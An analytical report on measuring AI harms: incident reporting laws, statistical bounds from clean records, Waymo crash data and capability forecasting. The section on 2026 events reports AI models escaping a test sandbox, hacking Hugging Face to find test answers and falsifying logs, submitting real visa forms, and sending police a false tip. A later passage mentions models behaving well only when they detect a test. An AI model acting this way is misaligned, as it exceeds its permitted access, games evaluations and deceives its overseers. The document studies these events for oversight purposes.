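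The harm estimate is the exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses. OpenAI's published test results implied that its default model responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
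| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The last step is to classify the trend. The harm is *escalating* if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and *receding* if both are falling. It is *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, and *concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising. The harm in the chatbot case is mitigating, even though there were 1.6 million more bad responses in 2025 than in 2024.

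To test this result, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random combinations within those ranges. About 59 percent of the combinations were classified as mitigating and 10 percent as escalating. The rest could not be classified, for instance because a trend was nearly flat.

These percentages deserve less weight than the procedure. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure largely cancels out the user numbers. The finding that conversations became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's scores for its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues also apply to every other company's chatbots. The scores come from conversations that OpenAI called challenging, so the share of bad responses in ordinary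 conversations may have been lower. OpenAI also gave no figures for the models it offered in early 2024. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although harm was calculated from exposure.

The direction of the change is still plausible, because OpenAI's newer models did much better on the same kind of test. But the estimate measures bad responses, not how many people hurt themselves.

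The method works less well for deliberate harm because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either.

### What mandatory reports add

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats incident reports much as epidemiologists treat early case counts in an epidemic. It makes up to three corrections. It first moves incidents from the date of the report to an estimated date of the event, because reports about self-driving cars arrived 170 days late on average. It then divides the result by a measure of exposure. If press attention distorts the count, it also removes the part that Google searches for the subject can explain.

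Statistical methods then split the corrected series into periods and assign each month to one of six phases. In order, the phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a steady level without mitigation, a steady level with mitigation, and rare occurrence with mitigation. Each phase has a suggested policy, such as early-warning monitoring for a rare harm or audits for a routine one.

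Self-driving cars offer a test of this procedure because California keeps a separate record that doesn't depend on press coverage. Every company that tests these cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. The state therefore collects both the incidents and the miles needed to calculate an incident rate.

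The two records barely resemble each other. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. Applying the six phases to each record separately gave matching results in 15 percent of months, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. One of the paper's co-authors, Sean McGregor, developed the AIID.

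From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. The paper takes this as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than more dangerous driving. That may be right, but the decline was not statistically significant. If there were no real trend, a slope at least that steep would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time.

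The paper concludes that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. It demonstrates this by using the locations and details of AIID reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise stopped. However, it assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe. The demonstration therefore detects changes in how much the cars drive, as the paper acknowledges, and could not show that a fleet had become more dangerous.

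Deepfakes have no equivalent of the mileage record, so the paper estimates exposure from the stars that programmers gave to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It finds a lasting increase in risk from March 2022. But stars measure a tool's popularity among programmers, not how many fakes people make with it. It is also uncertain whether the period after March 2022 should be classified as mitigated. The six-phase rules classify it that way, but the main text calls it unmitigated because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk.

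### Who must report, what, and by when

California's rules for self-driving tests apply to one technology in one state. The newer laws on AI incidents cover more kinds of system but a narrower range of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU and state definitions, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the federal process that began in October 2026.

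| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms; non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days |
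| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Developers, voluntarily, to three agencies | "Control incidents" and near misses | The White House demands immediate disclosure |

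The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish these reports.

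California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the most computationally expensive models. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

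Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt.

Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require figures on how much people used the model, so the reports will lack the denominator that makes California's collision data useful. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without names starting in January 2027.

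An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined incidents in terms of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version copies California's definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition and a 72-hour deadline, also starting in 2027. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a law based on training cost does not cover what agents do with smaller models. They add that companies that deploy downloadable models should also have a duty to report.

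No federal law clearly requires incident reports. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a defense official to design a process. Soon afterwards the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents.

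The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Events caused mainly by an attacker, for example through planted text that tricks the agent, don't count. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses. Earlier in 2026, Sidhu and colleagues had found no widely used system for collecting such reports in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

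### The rules against the events of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. A few days later OpenAI said that the intruder was a group of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

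A state official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the law's triggers. It is less clear whether the deception trigger applies, because an outside investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the law requires a report only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think it had.

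The EU's system did produce a report, because OpenAI notified the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that the Act required OpenAI to report, since the breach arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists.

That summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An outside partner's test environment had accidentally been connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

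Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to break into an outside system. The break-in rate should instead be calculated from the number of test runs with an accidental connection, which is likely to be far smaller.

The number of incidents is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as one incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same company's website. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem, along with how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people.

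On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Neither seems to have done much damage. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the tip was flagged as spam and not passed to investigators.

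Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the federal definition of a control incident. The police tip is harder to classify. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Whether the model broke a control therefore depends on how literally one reads that list.

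The model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". Most of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Because California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, Anthropic might have met it even if SB 53 had covered false tips. Such a deadline doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident.

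Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents after discovering them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a health statistics portal. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met California's definition. The state's first yearly summary might therefore list no incidents, even though the public learned of several that year.

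Matias and Zhang note that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, developers found similar incidents, none of which had been discovered or disclosed before. The count rose partly because companies had started looking, so this string of disclosures doesn't show how quickly the underlying problem grew.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends independent investigations of serious cases and mandatory reporting that covers near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that, after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

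Reason Foundation defends the present design in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that disclosure and incident reports let lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument because it was a demonstrated event that the reporting rule did not capture. A broader definition would still have drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have to check the alerts from automatic monitors, which is a heavy burden when there are many. The count would also jump in the definition's first year, even if the models behaved exactly as before.

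### Harms that counts measure well

The refund agent's ordinary wrongful refunds are easy to count. They happen every week, the payment server records them, and the shop knows which system issued them. The same server logs the agent's conversations, so the shop can also calculate the number of wrongful refunds per conversation. Collisions of self-driving cars in California are easy to measure for similar reasons.

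Frequency matters because small counts vary a lot by chance. If a shop records 100 wrongful refunds in a year, the underlying yearly average is probably between 81 and 122, at 95 percent confidence. If it records four, the range is about one to ten, and the number could double the next year even if nothing changed. These ranges assume the refunds occur independently.

To be counted, a harm also has to be visible. A collision leaves a damaged car and usually an upset driver, but someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot in private may tell nobody. Automatic monitoring doesn't fully solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38 percent of the incidents. For harms that are common but private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

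If investigators can also trace the harm to an operator, somebody can act on the count. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its autonomous driving and several states opened investigations. Investigators can rarely trace deepfakes to a single responsible company, but a platform can still control what appears on its own service. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that its adjusted measure of deepfake incidents fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy against deepfakes in August 2020. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the policy caused the fall, but the paper found no such fall after the international declarations and laws of 2022 to 2024.

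## What a clean record can prove

An empty record rules out the higher failure rates, and a longer one rules out more of them. But an empty record doesn't prove that a harm is impossible, as the example of the $100 billion loss showed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. An analyst can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

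(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so the 3 becomes 3.7. This is why Srivastava's 60 forced refund requests gave an upper bound of 6 percent and not 5.

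The bound of 3/n means that if the true incident rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in n trials would be less than one in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 3/n.

For ten years without a catastrophe, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent, on the yearly chance of one. A yearly chance of one in five is therefore compatible with ten clean years. Ruling out yearly chances above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean years.

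Running many copies adds trials only if the copies fail independently. If 1,000 firms run agents for three years and the danger is a flaw in a model they all share, the record counts as three trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound on the yearly chance of failure is 63 percent.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate through testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

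The standard is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours in the fleet's lifetime, a thirtieth of the number needed to show that it met the standard. They also point out that the requirement at the time excluded software faults.

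In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined several ways to shorten the test. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies of such a system at once would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

Another approach is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, fixing bugs reduced a program's chance of failure per input from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the required level, about three failures in 10^15 inputs. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

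Engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

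The experiment would take too long with more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments therefore can't establish independence for very reliable systems, though they can refute it. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards faces the same difficulty.

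According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who gives even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test must have been nearly as confident in the program before the test began.

### How many miles without a death

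*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

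That figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than the human rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to establish the cars' safety, as measured by deaths, before offering them to the public.

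Google's project later became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but Waymo drove it on public streets while running a taxi service, so gathering the evidence exposed the public to the risk being measured.

The miles also included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then ran over and killed the rider, and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident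 in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the human figure of 1.09. But the 95 percent upper bound is 2.3, more than twice the human figure. Excluding both deaths, because other drivers seem to have caused them, lowers the bound to 1.10, still just above the human figure. A consistent comparison would also exclude deaths caused by others from the human benchmark, which would lower it and increase the mileage needed to show a rate below it.

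The national rate is a rough benchmark. It includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo is a stricter test. Waymo instead uses local benchmarks that count crashed vehicles, and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

With two deaths on record, the bound would reach the national rate at about 580 million miles if nobody else died. In August 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported a third death. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, and police said nobody was at fault. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 710 million miles.

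### What Waymo's mileage does establish

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The percentages and differences that Waymo publishes imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain these gaps. A count of three is compatible with an underlying average of up to about 7.8, which is less than a seventh of 58.

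Errors in the benchmark are a more serious concern. Waymo raises the human injury figure because the federal road-safety agency estimates that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

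These results cover only crashes on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates, and only those in which something touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash outside the comparison. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

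The human benchmark leaves out such crashes too, but driverless cars may cause them more often. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that most involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes almost always came from too much caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. A car that makes different mistakes from a human driver can have fewer crashes overall and still cause more of certain kinds.

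### When the largest losses are missing from the record

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures occur, but not on how much harm each one does. Some losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. For these losses, the average so far is usually below the true average because the record is too short to include the largest events.

Take an invented type of incident. Nine in ten incidents cost $1,000, nine in 100 cost $10,000, nine in 1,000 cost $100,000, and so on, up to one in a million that costs $1 billion. Each level below the last adds $900 to the average, and the last adds $1,000, so the true average is $6,400. A typical record, with each level appearing about as often as its probability implies, would look like this:

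| Incidents recorded | Largest loss so far | Average loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $2,800 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $4,600 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $6,400 |

After 100 incidents, the average loss so far is below the true average about 90 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, a single large loss has made it far too high. Someone who watched the average rise over the years might conclude that the incidents were getting worse, although nothing about them had changed.

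Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, is a partial remedy. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record by fitting a curve to the largest floods and extending it. The method assumes that future extremes will have the same causes as past ones. In the invented refund shop, the $2 million fraud has a different cause from the ordinary wrongful refunds, so a curve fitted to those refunds would not reveal it.

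### Catastrophes that leave no observers

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to find it in the historical record. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the record misleadingly reassuring about such events.

An example with 100 planets like Earth illustrates the argument. Half of them suffer a certain kind of catastrophe, and observers survive on only one in ten of those. Observers then exist on 55 planets, five of which have had the catastrophe. An estimate of its frequency based on these 55 planets would be 9 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes less survivable.

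Teruji Thomas's "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024) denies that this effect biases risk estimates in the way survivorship bias does. The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and both seem equally likely at first. Humanity then survives for 300 years, which had a 5 percent chance under the higher risk and a 97 percent chance under the lower. Someone who counts survival as evidence now favors the lower risk by about 20 to 1. Someone who takes survival as given, on the grounds that nobody could have observed anything else, stays at even odds.

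For AI, whether we count survival as evidence makes little difference so far. After five years, counting it would shift the odds from even to about 1.05 to 1. The question doesn't arise for car crashes, fraud and most other disasters, because they leave plenty of people to record them.

### Records earned by an earlier system

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the record. Software developers break that assumption whenever they change the program, even to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. To be confident in the fix, the developer has to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

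Waymo's mileage total combines many versions of its software and hardware. The company says that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it tests each new version separately before release. The total was about 170 million miles at the end of 2025, so Waymo drove about 101 million in the first half of 2026. Even if nobody had died in those six months, those miles alone would give an upper bound of about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national rate.

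Pooling is easier to defend for a car whose task stays the same than for a general-purpose AI model whose successor can do new things. If a model can't help plan a serious cyberattack, its clean record on cyberattacks is no evidence that a successor that can help is safe. A change of users matters too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

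A developer might instead appeal to its history of releasing safe models. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone who began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product also succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After nine safe models, the formula gives a 10/11 probability that the tenth is safe, leaving a 9 percent chance that it is not. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic because it treats each new product as a fair sample from the same population as the earlier ones.

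### What engineering knowledge can add

All these limits apply when the record is the only evidence. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini wrote that the conclusion of Kalra and Paddock's calculation is right if distance driven without an accident is the only evidence of safety.

Engineers usually have more to go on than a clean record. They can build a structure to hold more than it will carry in use, keep a design simple, or change a proven design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini accept these as legitimate grounds for confidence but find them weaker for software. A beam that holds ten tons will also hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

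Waymo has this sort of evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's large reduction in serious injuries is also relevant, since serious and fatal crashes share many causes. But a simulation of human crashes can't reveal errors that human drivers rarely make, such as stopping in a freeway lane because the car isn't cleared to drive there.

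An engineering argument may be wrong, so *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) includes an expert's confidence in a claim when calculating the chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that an emergency shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The chance of failure at the next use could then be slightly more than one in 100, about a thousand times the maximum the expert claimed.

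A short test removes much of that doubt. Suppose the system works 1,000 times in a row under realistic conditions. That rules out a system that always fails and, by Bayes' theorem, almost rules out one that fails often. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 1,000 uses. Even if all the doubt is placed on that possibility, the chance of failure at the next use is about one in 73,000. Someone with no prior opinion, judging by the test alone, would put it at about one in 1,000.

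The improvement depends on the expert's 99 percent confidence. At 90 percent, the same test gives about one in 20,000. Littlewood and Strigini expected smaller gains from combining evidence because they doubted that a software method's track record could justify such strong confidence. The tests must also resemble real use. If an AI model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise, 1,000 clean trials remove little of the doubt.

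## Estimating what a model will do before training and before release

A new model has no track record. Before training it, the developer can only forecast its abilities from smaller models and the trend across earlier ones. After training, the developer can test the model and try to estimate failure rates from the results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared both kinds of estimate with what happened later, so we partly know how large the errors are.

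### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training loss measures how badly they predict on average. As developers add computing power (compute) and data, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

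A low loss isn't dangerous in itself, so the forecaster has to get from compute to a score on some test of ability. For its Llama 3 models, Meta did this in two stages, first predicting how much probability the model would give to the right answer, and then converting that probability into a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that going directly from compute to the score works better, because the errors of the two stages compound. Their formula is

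−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses, and C is the compute. The forecaster fits A and α separately for each test. With A = 1 and α = 0.2, for instance, successive tenfold increases in compute could take a model from 2 percent to 8, 20, 37, 53 and 67 percent. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the score nears 100 percent.

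Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 common tests was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. OpenAI had earlier extrapolated further, predicting GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The average followed the trend, but larger models did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems.

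Other researchers have had less success. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved predictably as the training loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Small differences in set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean curve in one research group's set-up but went up and down in another's.

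The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, chose popular tests and predicted only a short distance ahead. They also excluded any model that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. That is sensible for an ordinary test, but it would leave no data to fit for a dangerous skill that no small model has yet.

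*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a newer method, a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far in training and its loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a standard curve. The forecast needs results from early in the training run, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

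### Why a dangerous skill can appear suddenly

The training loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and very little of that text concerns hacking or viruses. A model could get much better at either subject without a visible change in the average.

Many dangerous tasks also require a long series of steps to go right. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, and a model has the same, independent chance of completing each one. At 70 percent per step, the whole attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent it succeeds about once in 90, at 90 percent about once in eight, and at 97 percent more than half the time. The model's skill at each step improves gradually, but someone who tests only the whole attack, 100 times at each of these four levels, will probably see no successes at the first, about one at the second, about a dozen at the third, and more than 50 at the fourth.

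In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that giving partial credit makes the curve smooth. Lourie and colleagues accept that this works for some tasks but note that others still jump. Partial credit helps forecasters because it shows progress while the success rate for the whole task is still near zero. But they have to know the steps in advance, and an attack harms its victim only when the last step succeeds.

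### Forecasting from trends across models

Outsiders usually can't apply scaling laws because companies no longer reveal how much compute they use. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 models and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026. Most outside forecasters therefore plot scores against release dates and extend the line.

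The best-known trend line comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR revised its tasks, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year.

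A forecast from early 2026 shows how much the assumed rate of progress matters. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says its author allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, but considered that too low within about a month. The forecast would also be hard to check, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed human experts on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

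Forecasters have also expected too much. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. People who answered a forecasting survey expected 88 percent by the end of the year, but the best models reached about 80. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI finds the shortfall puzzling because flawed questions don't seem to account for it.

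Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by fitting each to older results and checking it against newer ones. On three of four measures, progress had sped up since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A straight line through the earlier data would have underestimated later progress on these measures. Epoch couldn't determine which faster curve was right. The three measures also lean toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

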